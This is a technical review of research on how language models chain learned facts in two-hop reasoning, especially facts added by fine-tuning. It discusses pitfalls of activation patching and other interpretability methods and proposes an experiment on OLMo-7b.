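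The factor of two arises because the model needs some facts twice. It looks up the first hop in its lower layers and the second in its upper layers, so a fact that serves as a second hop needs a copy in the upper layers. Training doesn't lead the model to make that copy for a plain fact. Wang and colleagues found support for this in another task, where the model compared two entities by an attribute such as age. The model could look up both facts at once in its lower layers, and it could use plain facts in this task too. EleutherAI's *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* found similar evidence by measuring how the amount a transformer can learn grows with its size. Answering two-hop questions directly seems to require learning each fact twice, while answering them with written reasoning does not.

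Wang and colleagues tested plain facts only in pairs. *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2025) tested each hop separately. The model eventually learned to use a plain fact as the first hop, provided that the second hop was practised, but it never learned to use one as the second hop.

They then removed certain facts from the second hop of every training query but left them in the first. The model could no longer use those facts as second hops, though it still used them as first hops. Using a fact as a second hop therefore depends on training with it in that role. The more often a fact appeared as a second hop in training, the earlier the model could use it as one.

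The same experiments raise a problem for the maps of base models. Before the model could chain from plain first-hop facts, Ye and colleagues could already read the bridge entity from its internal state in 81% of cases with the logit lens, and in 99% with a method closer to Patchscopes. A readable "Tokyo" in the running vector therefore doesn't mean that later layers can use it. Success at chaining was more closely related to whether the model represented the same bridge entity similarly in different queries.

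### What the upper layers learn

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) examines why single facts don't prepare the upper layers for the second hop. The researchers trained an eight-layer transformer on the same kind of data and found the same pattern. Using the logit lens, they located the transition at layer 5. By then, the model represents the bridge entity at the position of the first relation, and after that the final answer starts to appear at the position of the second relation.

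The researchers tested this with activation patching. Suppose a query goes from John Doe through Tokyo to Japanese. They replace the layer 5 vector that represents Tokyo with one from a single fact about another Tokyo resident, then check whether the model still answers "Japanese". Early in training, the model usually doesn't, because its representation of Tokyo depends on which person led to it. Patching in vectors from practised facts starts to work at about the time the model learns to answer new queries about those facts. Patching in vectors from plain facts starts to work later, as the model learns to use plain facts as first hops.

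Replacing the vector with random noise lowered accuracy, so the model uses that position. The researchers also replaced the state at the second relation with one from a query with a different answer, to check that the original answer wasn't already stored there. This test is close to the one described earlier for whether a new fact goes through the same computation as an old one, although here the model learned all its facts in one training run.

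The patching results explain why plain facts can work as first hops. To find out why they fail as second hops, the researchers compared what the upper layers do in single-fact and two-hop queries. When the model completes the single fact "Tokyo, language", its lower layers have found "Japanese" by layer 5, and the upper layers only have to turn that representation into an output. The study calls this *mapping*. In the query about John Doe, layer 5 holds "Tokyo" at one position and "language" at another, so the upper layers must combine the two and look up the answer. The study calls this *reasoning*. Training on single facts teaches the upper layers only mapping, not the reasoning that a second hop requires.

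Two measurements support this distinction. If the upper layers only map, a single matrix W should be enough to predict the final vector from the vector at layer 5:

h_final ≈ W h₅

The prediction was almost perfect for single facts but much worse for two-hop queries. Blocking attention to the earlier position in layers 6 to 8 had little effect on single facts but reduced two-hop accuracy to nearly zero.

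The strongest evidence comes from an experiment in which the researchers continued training only the upper layers of the finished model on the plain facts. They fed these layers the vectors that represent each entity and relation at layer 5, instead of the usual symbols. This training included no two-hop queries about plain facts, yet the model became much better at using plain facts as second hops. The extra training took 7,750 steps, compared with 3.5 million for the original model.

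### Using the same layers twice

The study also proposes a change that makes the extra training unnecessary. In a *looped* transformer, the top four layers have the same weights as the bottom four, so each query goes through the same set of layers twice. A fact that the model learns to look up on the first pass should be available on the second, as long as the layers can read their own output as input. The table gives accuracy for GPT-style models. The last column uses real facts from Wikidata, written in ordinary sentences.

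| First hop | Second hop | Standard model | Looped, invented facts | Looped, real facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practised | Practised | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Plain | Practised | over 80% | 97% | 98% |
| Practised | Plain | near 0% | 97% | 79% |
| Plain | Plain | near 0% | 84% | 66% |

An appendix reports lower scores for a looped model, about 80% with a plain first hop and 60% with two plain facts, perhaps because it has fewer layers. These scores are still far higher than the standard model's with plain second hops.

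Looping also brought the model's internal representations closer to its inputs. The researchers measured the cosine similarity between the vector for the bridge entity at layer 5 and the vector for the same entity at layer 1, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction and 0 means that they are unrelated. The similarity was 0.81 in the looped model and about 0 in the standard one.

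However, shared weights may not be enough for facts added later. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* also used transformers with shared weights. After the models had learned to chain facts, the researchers fine-tuned them on 2,000 new facts, along with 8,000 old ones and two-hop queries about the old ones. These are the models that could use a new fact as the first hop but not as the second. To use it as the second, they needed either another long period of training or many more examples of the new facts in combinations.

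The looped model had trained on its plain facts from the beginning, which may explain the difference. It had more than a million steps to bring all its facts into a form that both passes could use. A short fine-tuning run may only store the new facts without bringing them into that form.

### People who never appear in two-hop text

Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, looked for the same limits in ordinary language. They trained a small GPT-2 model (124 million parameters) from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography includes details such as a birthday and a university, plus the names of one friend and one enemy. After further training on questions that need only one fact, the model answered 97% of them correctly, but it answered only about 1% of two-hop questions, such as when someone's friend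 was born. Versions with up to 774 million parameters did no better.

Karmim and colleagues then added two-hop sentences to the pretraining text for half the people. They fine-tuned the model on questions about three-quarters of this exposed group and tested it on the remaining quarter and the unexposed half.

| Two-hop text in pretraining | Exposed people | Unexposed people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 1% |
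| Sentences that name the friend | 2% | 2% |
| Sentences that leave out the friend's name | 54% | 1% |
| Structured records that leave out the friend's name | 71% | 1% |
| Sentences and records of both kinds | 76% | 1% |

A second model with the same number of parameters and a Llama-based design reached 78% for exposed people and also stayed at chance for the others.

The scores for exposed people may not reflect chaining. A sentence such as "Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford" directly answers a two-hop question, so the model could have memorised the answer. Sentences that also named the friend did not help by themselves, perhaps because the model could learn them as facts about the friend. In the best condition, the model's two-hop accuracy was only 60% on questions where it knew both single facts, lower than the overall 76%. If the two figures cover comparable questions, the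 model did better when it was missing at least one of the facts needed for a chain. All groups also stayed near 1% on three-hop questions.

Karmim and colleagues conclude that latent composition requires exposure to two-hop text during pretraining. That conclusion is too broad if it means that the starting entity must have appeared in such text, because Nadia Hassan-Virtanen never had, and Llama 3 8B could still answer some questions about her favourite language. In Karmim and colleagues' data, unexposed people have only unexposed friends and enemies, so both hops use facts that the model has only seen separately. In the example of John Doe and Tokyo, by contrast, only John Doe is new to the model. The closest test to that example would be to give an unexposed person a friend from the exposed group.

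### A measure taken before fine-tuning

The experiments so far show which roles a fact can play after training. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, asked whether one can tell from the base model which of its facts will support new learning.

The researchers built new relations on top of facts the model had already learned, such as that Paris and Munich are in Europe. They assigned each continent a random animal, with the crab for Europe, and fine-tuned the model on statements that gave some places their continent's animal as an emblem in a fictional novel. The fine-tuning data included the statement that the emblem of Paris is the crab, but not the rule that connects animals to continents. The researchers then tested whether the model gave the crab as the emblem of Munich, which was not in the fine-tuning data.

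Before fine-tuning, they measured how easily a simple classifier could read the old answer, here the continent, from the base model's internal state at the last token of the place name. They call this *pre-linearity*. They first reduced each state h to 16 numbers:

z_k = v_k · (h − μ) / σ_k, for k = 1 to 16

Here μ is the average state, the v_k are the 16 directions in which the states vary most, and σ_k is the spread along each direction. A linear classifier then predicted the continent from these numbers. The researchers tested it only on places it had not trained on, and subtracted from its score the score they would get by always guessing the most common answer.

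Across 70 relations, pre-linearity strongly predicted how well the new relation extended to places left out of fine-tuning. The correlation was between 0.87 and 0.92 in each of 11 models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. It was still 0.70 to 0.82 after controlling for how well the model recalled the old facts, the number of subjects and answers, and how often the subjects appeared in a large collection of pretraining text. Recall of the old facts was less predictive, with a correlation of 0.63 to 0.74, which fell to between 0.40 and 0.58 after controlling for pre-linearity.

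The models' mistakes were also related to the classifier's guesses. For example, a model might give Munich the animal for Asia when Asia was one of the classifier's top three guesses for Munich. Matches like this made up 21.5% of the errors, compared with 8.8% when the researchers shuffled the wrong answers. The base model's own top three answers matched 11.5% of the errors, compared with 7.3% after shuffling.

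This is good evidence that fine-tuning builds on structure that the base model already has. But Mehri and Schütze did not make any relation more or less linear to see whether generalisation changed, so something else could cause both the linearity and the generalisation. They also didn't test two-hop queries. The model could learn to go directly from the features that make Munich recognisably European to the crab, without using "Europe" as an intermediate step. The measure can't be applied to John Doe, since the base model has no information about him, but it could be applied to cities and their languages, where it might predict which questions about a new resident the fine-tuned model will answer.

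### Why OLMo-7b succeeded where others failed

The table below groups the results by which hop is new. For the models trained from scratch, a "new" fact is one that appeared in training only on its own, never in a two-hop query. A dash means the experiment had no comparable test.

| Model | New first hop | New second hop | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7b, fine-tuned | mean rank 0.00 of 20 | mean rank 1.80 of 20 | – |
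| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned | about 20% correct | – | chance |
| Small transformers with shared weights, fine-tuned | succeed | fail | – |
| Eight-layer transformer, from scratch | over 80% correct | near 0% | near 0% |
| GPT-2, from scratch | – | – | 1–2% |

Much of the apparent conflict disappears when we count how many of the combined facts were new. Every experiment that combined a new first hop with a familiar second one had at least some success, and no experiment gave OLMo-7b a test like the one about Russ and Hay. Balesni and colleagues provide the best evidence, because they found both success and failure in the same model. Their two experiments also differed in other ways, but preliminary tests suggested that the learning rate, the number of training passes and the use of paraphrases did not explain the different results.

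When a model fails to combine two new facts, the problem may therefore lie with the second fact. Balesni and colleagues suspect that a model learns to produce "Hay" when asked about Russ's spouse, but not in a form that it can use as input for the next lookup. This is close to the distinction between mapping and reasoning. Tokyo and Scala appear in both roles many times in the pretraining data, but Hay appears in very few sentences.

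Models sometimes score above chance on questions that combine two new facts, though. In the study of the knowing–using gap, models answered 5% to 18% of these questions correctly, and Zhang, Li and Wu reported 38.8% for Llama 3 8B with worked examples in the prompt. The first study used real medical facts, which are sometimes guessable. In the second, if the texts about an invented country gave both its capital and the capital's animal, the effect of the two facts sharing a document could explain some of the result.

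The choice of measure explains less. It probably accounts for some of the difference between a perfect mean rank in OLMo-7b and 20% accuracy in Llama 3 8B, though Llama also lacked about a third of the old facts it needed. But the measure can't explain the failure to combine two new facts, because even the probability of the right answer didn't improve in that case.

Model size doesn't explain that failure either, because GPT-4o failed along with much smaller models. Wang and colleagues found that larger versions of their transformer learned faster but had the same weakness. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* found that newer frontier models are much better at chaining facts they already know, but we can't infer from this how they would handle facts added by fine-tuning.

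Broad pretraining probably helps, since it gives a model practice with the same entity in many roles. Allen-Zhu recommends adding simple two-hop examples to pretraining data well before the first trillion tokens, so that a model prepares for reasoning while it acquires knowledge. The evidence that breadth helps is indirect, because none of these experiments changed only the breadth of pretraining. The models trained from scratch also differ from OLMo-7b in size and type of data.

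### The disagreement over new second hops

Results still conflict on whether models can use new facts as second hops. All four models that Feng and colleagues fine-tuned could do so at least to some extent. In the controlled experiments, standard transformers could not use a fact as a second hop if they had never been trained to use it that way. Fine-tuning the small transformers with shared weights gave the same result.

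Both lines of research indicate that the fact has to be in the upper layers. OLMo-7b did better with new mayors when only its last eight layers could change, and the eight-layer transformer improved when its upper layers alone were trained on plain facts. They differ on whether ordinary training puts a usable copy there. It seems to have done so in OLMo-7b, at least in part.

One possible reason is that OLMo-7b's late layers already contained a link from each city, such as Tokyo, to a mayor. The model had probably read about earlier mayors of these cities, sometimes in sentences that identified the city indirectly. Fine-tuning would then only have had to change the name at the end of that link. In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, each new fact paired an entity with a relation it had never had before, so the models had no existing link to update. Feng and colleagues' invented rule about cities and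 animals also fits this explanation. The rule was entirely new, but the training sentences about people's animals gave OLMo-7b practice in going from each city to its animal.

The choice of measure may also matter more here than for first hops. A mean rank of 1.80 among twenty names means that, on average, about 9% of the wrong names ranked above the right one. With the 2,000 answers in the symbolic experiments, the same share would put about 190 wrong answers above the right one, and exact match would probably be close to zero. The small transformers may therefore have learned something about their new second hops that accuracy didn't capture.

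Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by fine-tuning OLMo-7b on new mayors for half of a large set of cities and on the holders of an invented office for the other half. They would then ask about both kinds of officeholder by mentioning a landmark instead of the city, and report both exact match and the rank of the correct answer. If the model could name the mayors but not the holders of the invented office, the existing links would probably explain the difference. If it ranked the correct answers high for both but rarely generated them, much of the disagreement would come from how researchers have scored the answers.

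## What a before-and-after comparison cannot establish

Suppose a model reliably answers two-hop questions about facts it learned in fine-tuning. To find where it stores those facts, researchers change some of its weights or activations and see how its answers change. Inferring from the results that the same components store new facts and combine old ones requires assumptions, and nearly all the methods described so far depend on them.

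A large change in a component's weights does not establish that the component matters. Suppose fine-tuning adds 10ukᵀ to a matrix, where u and k are vectors of length 1 and the matrix receives k only at the start of a document. If the vector c for "Doe" also has length 1 and is at right angles to k, this change adds nothing at John Doe's name. Suppose fine-tuning also adds 0.1ucᵀ. This second change is a hundred times smaller, but it is the only one that affects the model's answer about his city.

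Conversely, an unchanged component may be essential. The components that turn Tokyo into "Japanese" may keep their old weights, in which case a list of changed components will omit them. The scores that Feng and colleagues use address both problems well, because the informative score measures a change by its effect and the downstream score picks up components that didn't change. But a high downstream score shows only that a component's old weights can help, not that the model needs them.

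### The choice of prompt and score

Causal tracing, the method behind ROME, damages a prompt by adding noise to the subject's name. Zhang and Nanda examined how much the result depends on the noise in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023). They collected 145 pairs of factual prompts for GPT-2 XL, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". They damaged each prompt either by adding noise to the landmark's name or by replacing that name with the other landmark's, then restored the MLP activations of five neighbouring layers at the last token of the name.

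The effect had a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but the peak hardly stood out with the other landmark's name. When different numbers of layers were restored together, the peak was always two to five times as high with noise as with the name.

The scoring method also affected the results. One method uses the probability of "Paris", and another uses the logit difference, which is the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of "Paris" and "Rome". The table shows the total effect at the last token of the landmark's name divided by the total effect at its middle tokens.

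| How the prompt was damaged | Scored by probability | Scored by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Another landmark's name | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

All four cells use the same model and the same facts, but one combination of choices makes the last token look four times as important as the middle ones, while another makes it look less important than they are.

Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal workings. Their evidence comes from a task in which GPT-2 Small has to supply "Mary" after "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". A few late attention heads find the right name and copy it. On normal prompts, these heads gave "Mary" an average attention of 0.58. When the researchers replaced the second "John" with "Mary", the heads attended instead to "John", the right answer to the new prompt. When they added noise to the second "John",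 the heads divided their attention almost evenly, with 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other. Restoring the outputs of the earlier heads that guide these late heads fully repaired the answer after the name swap but only half repaired it after the noise.

Probability has its own weakness, because it can't fall below zero. Two heads in GPT-2 Small make the right name less likely. Replacing the names had already lowered the right name's average probability to 0.03, so no head could lower it by more than that. The probability score detected only one of the two heads, while the logit difference detected both. Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend replacing names and using logit differences.

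Comparing two models on the same prompt removes the need to choose a damaged prompt, but researchers still have to choose a score. The score that Feng and colleagues use can also reflect a general boost to all the possible answers. Scoring the difference between "Japanese" and the language of another new person's city would cancel out that boost.

### States the model never produces

Noise is an extreme case of a wider problem. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) point out in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that even a patch made entirely of natural activations can create an unnatural state. For example, if all natural states of one kind lie within a circle of radius r around the origin, one state at the edge has coordinates (r, 0) and another has (0, r). Combining the first coordinate of one with the second of the other gives (r, r), which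 is 1.41r from the origin, outside the circle. Grant and colleagues prove that such combinations exist for almost any shape, and found the same kind of drift away from natural states in three common methods for altering the activations of real models.

The difference does no harm if later layers ignore it, but sometimes they don't. In one example, a small network with three hidden units assigns an input to class A if the units' total is above zero. An experimenter shifts two class B states by the average difference between the classes.

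| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, first example | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A, second example | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B, either example | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B, first example, shifted | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Class B, second example, shifted | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both shifted states count as class A, but the first does so through unit 3, which is inactive in every natural example. The result that seems to confirm the experimenter's hypothesis therefore relies on a mechanism the network never normally uses.

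A hybrid of two models raises the same concern. When Feng and colleagues put one fine-tuned block into the base model, the block receives inputs from layers it wasn't trained with and sends its output to layers that weren't trained on such output. This mismatch may be the cause if "Japanese" doesn't appear, and if it does appear, it may come from an interaction between layers that occurs in neither original model.

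The size of the mismatch depends on the model. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) replaced fine-tuned models' activations with those of the original models, one direction at a time. In two models, replacing activations along directions chosen only for comparison had almost no effect on predictions. In Gemma 3 1B, it made predictions noticeably worse, which the researchers attribute to a large drift between the two versions' representations. A failed patch in such a model would be weak evidence of where the model stores a fact.

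The best available reply is to measure how unusual each patched state is. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' responses, does this with the Mahalanobis distance:

D = √((a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ))

Here a is the patched activation, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of normal activations. The library flags a patch as suspect if D is above 2 and the patch substantially affects the output. This cut-off needs care because an ordinary vector with 4,096 independent dimensions has a raw distance of about 64 (the square root of 4,096). It would be safer to set the threshold using normal activations that were not used to estimate μ and Σ. For a hybrid model, the researcher should calculate one distance from the base model's normal states and another from the fine-tuned model's.

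Grant and colleagues also advise repeating an intervention in different contexts. In an extension of their small network, the same shifted state leads to class A in one context and to an unrelated third class in another. For John Doe, researchers could repeat the intervention while asking about his city's language in several wordings, and also about the city's mayor.

### Dormant pathways

Some researchers patch a single direction within a component's activations instead of the whole component. If v is a vector of length 1 along that direction, patching from prompt A into prompt B gives

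patched = act_B + (v · act_A − v · act_B) v

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how such a patch can change the answer even though the model doesn't normally use that direction. This happens when the patched direction is the sum of a *disconnected* direction, which differs between the two prompts but can't affect the output, and a *dormant* direction, which can affect the output but has the same value for both prompts. Patching along the sum uses the difference in the disconnected direction to change the value of the dormant one.

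In their smallest example, a network turns an input x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x). It multiplies them by 0, 2 and 1 and adds the results, so the output is x. Only the third value carries the signal, because the first is disconnected (its weight is 0) and the second is dormant (it is always 0). With x = 1, the hidden values are (1, 0, 1). If an experimenter patches from a run with x = 5 along the direction halfway between the first two values, the hidden values become (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch produces the output for x = 5 without changing the third value, so the experimenter could wrongly conclude that the network stores its input along the patched direction.

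Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small in the task about John and Mary. They used optimisation to find the direction that best represented which name came first, once in the MLP block of layer 8 and once in the running vector after that layer. The table shows how far each patch reduced the logit difference between the right and wrong names. A value above 100% means the model preferred the wrong name on average.

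| Where they patched | Learned direction | Without its disconnected part | All activations there |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP block | 46.7% | 13.5% | −8% |
| Running vector | 140.7% | 127.5% | 123.6% |

The direction in the running vector passes both checks. The direction in the MLP block loses most of its effect without the disconnected part, and patching the whole block slightly helps the model give the right name.

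In GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues found directions that replaced one known fact with another, and these also depended on a disconnected part. They then showed that ROME edits in layers 20 to 35 are close to interventions along a single direction. When they removed the disconnected part from those interventions, the rewrite score fell below 0.001. This could explain why Hase and colleagues found that ROME works in layers where tracing finds little sign of the fact. An edit is meant to change the model, so it may open a new route, but its success does not show that the fact was there before.

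In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who had developed the method for learning directions, reject the word "illusion". They argue that genuine directions can have a disconnected part too, because a model's states naturally vary in ways that the next matrix ignores. Their example is the third hidden value in the small network. Removing the disconnected part of that direction and patching from x = 5 into x = 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the direction that carries the signal would fail the test.

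That result depends on how the remaining part is scaled. Wu and colleagues note that Makelov and colleagues' code rescales it to length 1, and expect this to make the problem worse. But with that rescaling, the patch gives 5 for both the genuine and the illusory direction, because only one direction in this network affects the output. We therefore can't tell from this small network whether the test works.

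Wu and colleagues also object to the evidence from real models. The patch in the MLP block made GPT-2 Small predict the wrong name in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. A trivial change can look large when it is measured by logit difference. For example, if the right name's probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025 and the wrong name has the rest, the logit difference halves but the model still predicts the right name. In the experiments on facts, Makelov and colleagues learned each direction from a single pair and tested it on the same pair, so the direction may only have been fitted to produce that pair's answer.

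These criticisms are fair, but some of the evidence still holds. A ROME edit is meant to change one fact, so its dependence on the disconnected part can't be dismissed as overfitting to a single pair. Makelov and colleagues also found an even stronger direction of this kind after replacing the MLP block's weights with random numbers, which can't store anything about names. Both groups would deny that GPT-2 Small represents the order of the names in the MLP block, though for different reasons.

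For new facts, the danger comes mainly from edits and learned directions. Feng and colleagues and Nief and colleagues swap the weights of whole components, which involves no choice of direction. Anyone who learns a direction for John Doe's city should test it on people who weren't used to learn it, and check that patching the whole component has a similar effect.

### One change at a time

Most maps of a model come from testing components one by one, which can miss effects that depend on several components together. In the toy chain where both weights changed, neither new weight had much effect without the other, and real models also divide information among components. Wu and colleagues looked for the order of the names in individual attention heads in layer 8 of GPT-2 Small. Patching a single head never produced the expected change in the prediction. Patching the two most important heads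 together succeeded in less than 20% of cases, and patching the output of all the heads in the layer succeeded in about 48%.

Zhang and Nanda saw a similar effect with MLP blocks in GPT-2 XL. Restoring three, five or ten neighbouring layers together produced a peak effect 1.4 to 1.75 times the sum of their separate effects. They suggest that the layers may do something together that none can do alone, or that restoring them together stops damaged information from entering between them.

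Redundancy also hides how important a component is. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes how later parts of a model partly compensate for a missing component during factual recall. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, these later parts replace about 70% of what was lost, so a component can look less than a third as important as it is. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found this compensation in many later layers of several models, though it was noisy and varied between attention heads.

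The word "repair" suggests that components switch on when another fails. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offer a simpler explanation. They asked four models of seven to nine billion parameters whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons (single units of an MLP block) accounted for more than half of the preference for the right verdict. The researchers varied the signal in these neurons from its normal value (λ = 1), through a neutral value (λ = 0), to the value for the opposite verdict (λ = −1). They then measured how much each of 81 later neurons and other small parts contributed to the right answer. In most cases the contribution followed a straight line:

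contribution = own + γλ

The slope γ was reliably different from zero for 68 of the 81, and negative for 52 of those. A part with a negative slope always pushes against the main signal. When an experimenter removes that signal, the push also disappears, which looks like repair. In GPT-2 Small, seven of the ten later heads that the researchers tested on the two-name task behaved this way.

Both problems arise when an experimenter restores the base weights of one block. The model may still give John Doe's address because another block also learned it, or because a later component stops suppressing it. A single test can't distinguish these cases, but two tests narrow them down. Putting a component's new weights into the base model shows whether the change is sufficient to produce the answer, and putting its old weights back into the fine-tuned model shows whether the change is necessary.

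| New weights in the base model | Old weights in the fine-tuned model | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Answer appears | Answer disappears | The change supplies the fact, and nothing replaces it |
| Answer appears | Answer survives | Another component has a copy, or later ones compensate |
| No answer | Answer disappears | The change works only together with others |
| No answer | Answer survives | The change is irrelevant, or it is one of several partial copies |

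The same distinction applies to activations. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words. If two random words replace "Nobel Peace", restoring the neuron's output is enough to bring "Prize" back, but restoring the head's output isn't, because "Peace" is still missing. The head is necessary, but a search for sufficient activations would find only the neuron, because its output already includes the information the head copied.

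Testing every combination isn't possible. OLMo-7b has 1,056 components, which form 557,040 pairs and far more groups of three. A researcher can start with the 20 highest-scoring components, which form only 190 pairs, and also restore all 20 at once. If restoring all 20 removes the new answer but restoring each one alone doesn't, the fact has several copies within the group.

### The same place, a different job

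Even a perfect match between two lists of components wouldn't show that a component does the same thing for old and new facts. One neuron in Ahmad and colleagues' study of Gemma 2 9B lowered the score of the right verdict by 2.1 in the normal model. As they disturbed the two main neurons more strongly, its contribution rose to +3.9. Its weights hadn't changed, and someone who recorded only its location would miss the reversal. (Their strongest disturbances went well beyond the neurons' normal range, so a reversal this large may never happen in ordinary use.)

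Suppose an MLP block in layer 20 is on the lists for both known residents of Tokyo and John Doe. It might turn Tokyo into "Japanese" for known residents but only strengthen that answer for John Doe, with another block supplying it. Disabling the block would lower the probability of "Japanese" in both cases. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend path patching for such cases, in which a change reaches only one chosen later component. Cutting the path from Tokyo to the block should remove most of the signal for "Japanese" if the block supplies the answer, but leave most of it if the block only strengthens the answer.

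Path patching can show which components pass information to which others, but not what that information is. Swapping the internal states for the city between John Doe and a known resident of Paris, as described at the start, tests the content more directly. The two experiments are most useful on the same component, because together they test whether its state carries the city and whether the later component needs that state to produce the language.

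### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Nearly all the evidence on new facts comes from models trained on small, uniform sets of sentences. Minder and colleagues give a reason to doubt that the results carry over to ordinary training. They studied 33 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, each fine-tuned for a narrow purpose. They trained 20 themselves on synthetic documents containing false facts and got the remaining 13 from other researchers.

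The researchers ran each fine-tuned model and its original version on 10,000 samples of unrelated web text. For each of the first five tokens, they averaged the difference between the two models' running vectors in the middle layer across the samples. They then translated these averages into words with a version of Patchscopes, and the words often made the training topic obvious. For a model trained on false advice about baking, they included "Culinary". Between 20% and 80% of the top 20 words were relevant to the training topic, depending on the model and the type of training.

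They also gave the results to an AI agent, which had to work out what a model had been trained on. With the results and five questions to the model, the agent identified at least the broad topic in 91% of cases. Without the results, it did so in 39% of cases, even with 50 questions.

This probably happens because all the training documents share a topic, so a model can reduce its errors by representing that topic all the time. When Minder and colleagues replaced the fine-tuned model's activations along this direction with the original model's, predictions of the training documents got worse, while predictions of ordinary text improved in the Qwen and Llama models they tested.

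A score for John Doe's address could pick up this kind of change. After twenty sentences of the form "[Name] lives in [city]", a model might represent cities and residents more strongly in any text. The components responsible would help predict "Japanese" by making all languages and places more likely, but they wouldn't store anyone's address. If the base model also used these components for questions about cities, the two lists would overlap even though the components stored no new fact.

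Mixing other text into the training data weakens the traces. Minder and colleagues kept 40,000 training documents and added up to 80,000 samples of web text. Even one sample for every ten documents clearly reduced the traces. With as many samples as documents, the agent no longer reliably identified the topic. The added text also made the models learn the false facts less well, especially Llama 3.2 1B. Broad training of the kind that turns a base model into a chat assistant left little or no trace.

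These models trained on far more text than OLMo-7b did, and training on fewer documents also weakened the traces. Feng and colleagues' short training runs may therefore have left only faint traces, while Nief and colleagues' much longer runs may have left stronger ones. Researchers can quickly measure the traces in both cases by running the base and fine-tuned models on unrelated text.

### A test of the overlap

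The following test combines the methods above and does not come from any one study. It checks whether fine-tuning stores new facts in the same components that a base model uses to chain known facts. It would suit OLMo-7b, which has 1,024 attention heads and can chain new facts well.

1. **Map the base model.** Use only known people for whom patching the city changes the answer, and word the questions as for the new people. List the 50 heads that matter most for the first hop, and make a separate list for the second.
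2. **Fine-tune the model** on new people and their cities, mixed with ordinary text.
3. **Score the weight changes.** Put each head's new weights into the base model, and its old weights into the fine-tuned model. Use the logit difference between the right language and that of another new person's city. List the 50 heads with the largest effects.
4. **Compare the lists** with what chance would produce.
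5. **Disable the shared heads** and ask about both old and new people.

If both lists were random, each of the 50 heads on the first list would have a 50 in 1,024 chance of being on the second:

expected overlap = 50 × 50 / 1,024 ≈ 2.4

Six or more shared heads would occur about 3% of the time, and seven or more less than 1% of the time. But this calculation treats all layers alike. If both lists came entirely from the same eight layers, which contain 256 heads, chance alone would give

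50 × 50 / 256 ≈ 9.8

Seven shared heads would then be *fewer* than expected. The comparison should therefore keep fixed the number of heads that each list takes from each layer. Each layer has 32 heads, so if the two lists take a_l and b_l heads from layer l, the expected overlap is the sum of a_l × b_l / 32 over all layers.

Noise in the scores can have the opposite effect, making two lists differ even when the components are the same. To see how much agreement is possible, the researcher can make the first-hop list twice, once from each half of the known people. If those two lists share only 15 heads, an overlap of 12 with the list for the new facts is close to the maximum.

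The MLP blocks need their own comparison, because Feng and colleagues found the strongest informative scores there. There are only 32 blocks, so two lists of eight would share two on average by chance, and comparing the individual units inside the blocks would be better. As another check, the components that change when the model learns John Doe's address should overlap more with the first-hop list than with the second-hop list, and the reverse should hold for a new mayor of Tokyo.

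OLMo-7b chained new facts much better at the lower of two learning rates, although both rates seemed to teach it the facts equally well. Comparing the overlap at the two rates could test whether sharing components makes a new fact usable. If it does, the overlap should be larger at the lower rate. An equal overlap would suggest that something else explains the difference in chaining.

The comparison should test recall of single facts before and after the last step. The questions should cover only people whose city the model can name and cities whose language it can name. Even then, the facts may not be equally useful, because Mehri and Schütze found *inert* facts, which a model can recall but which don't support further generalisation. Choosing old facts that are similarly easy to read from the base model's internal states would reduce this difference.

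For the last step, the researcher would replace the output of each shared head with its average over prompts of the same form, then compare the effect with that of replacing random sets of heads in the same layers. If the shared heads store first-hop facts, the model should fail to name the cities of both known and new people, and should also fail the two-hop questions. If it can still name the cities but not the languages, the heads help chain facts rather than store them. If it fails for the known people but still answers correctly for John Doe, it has another way to reach his answer, even if the lists share many heads.
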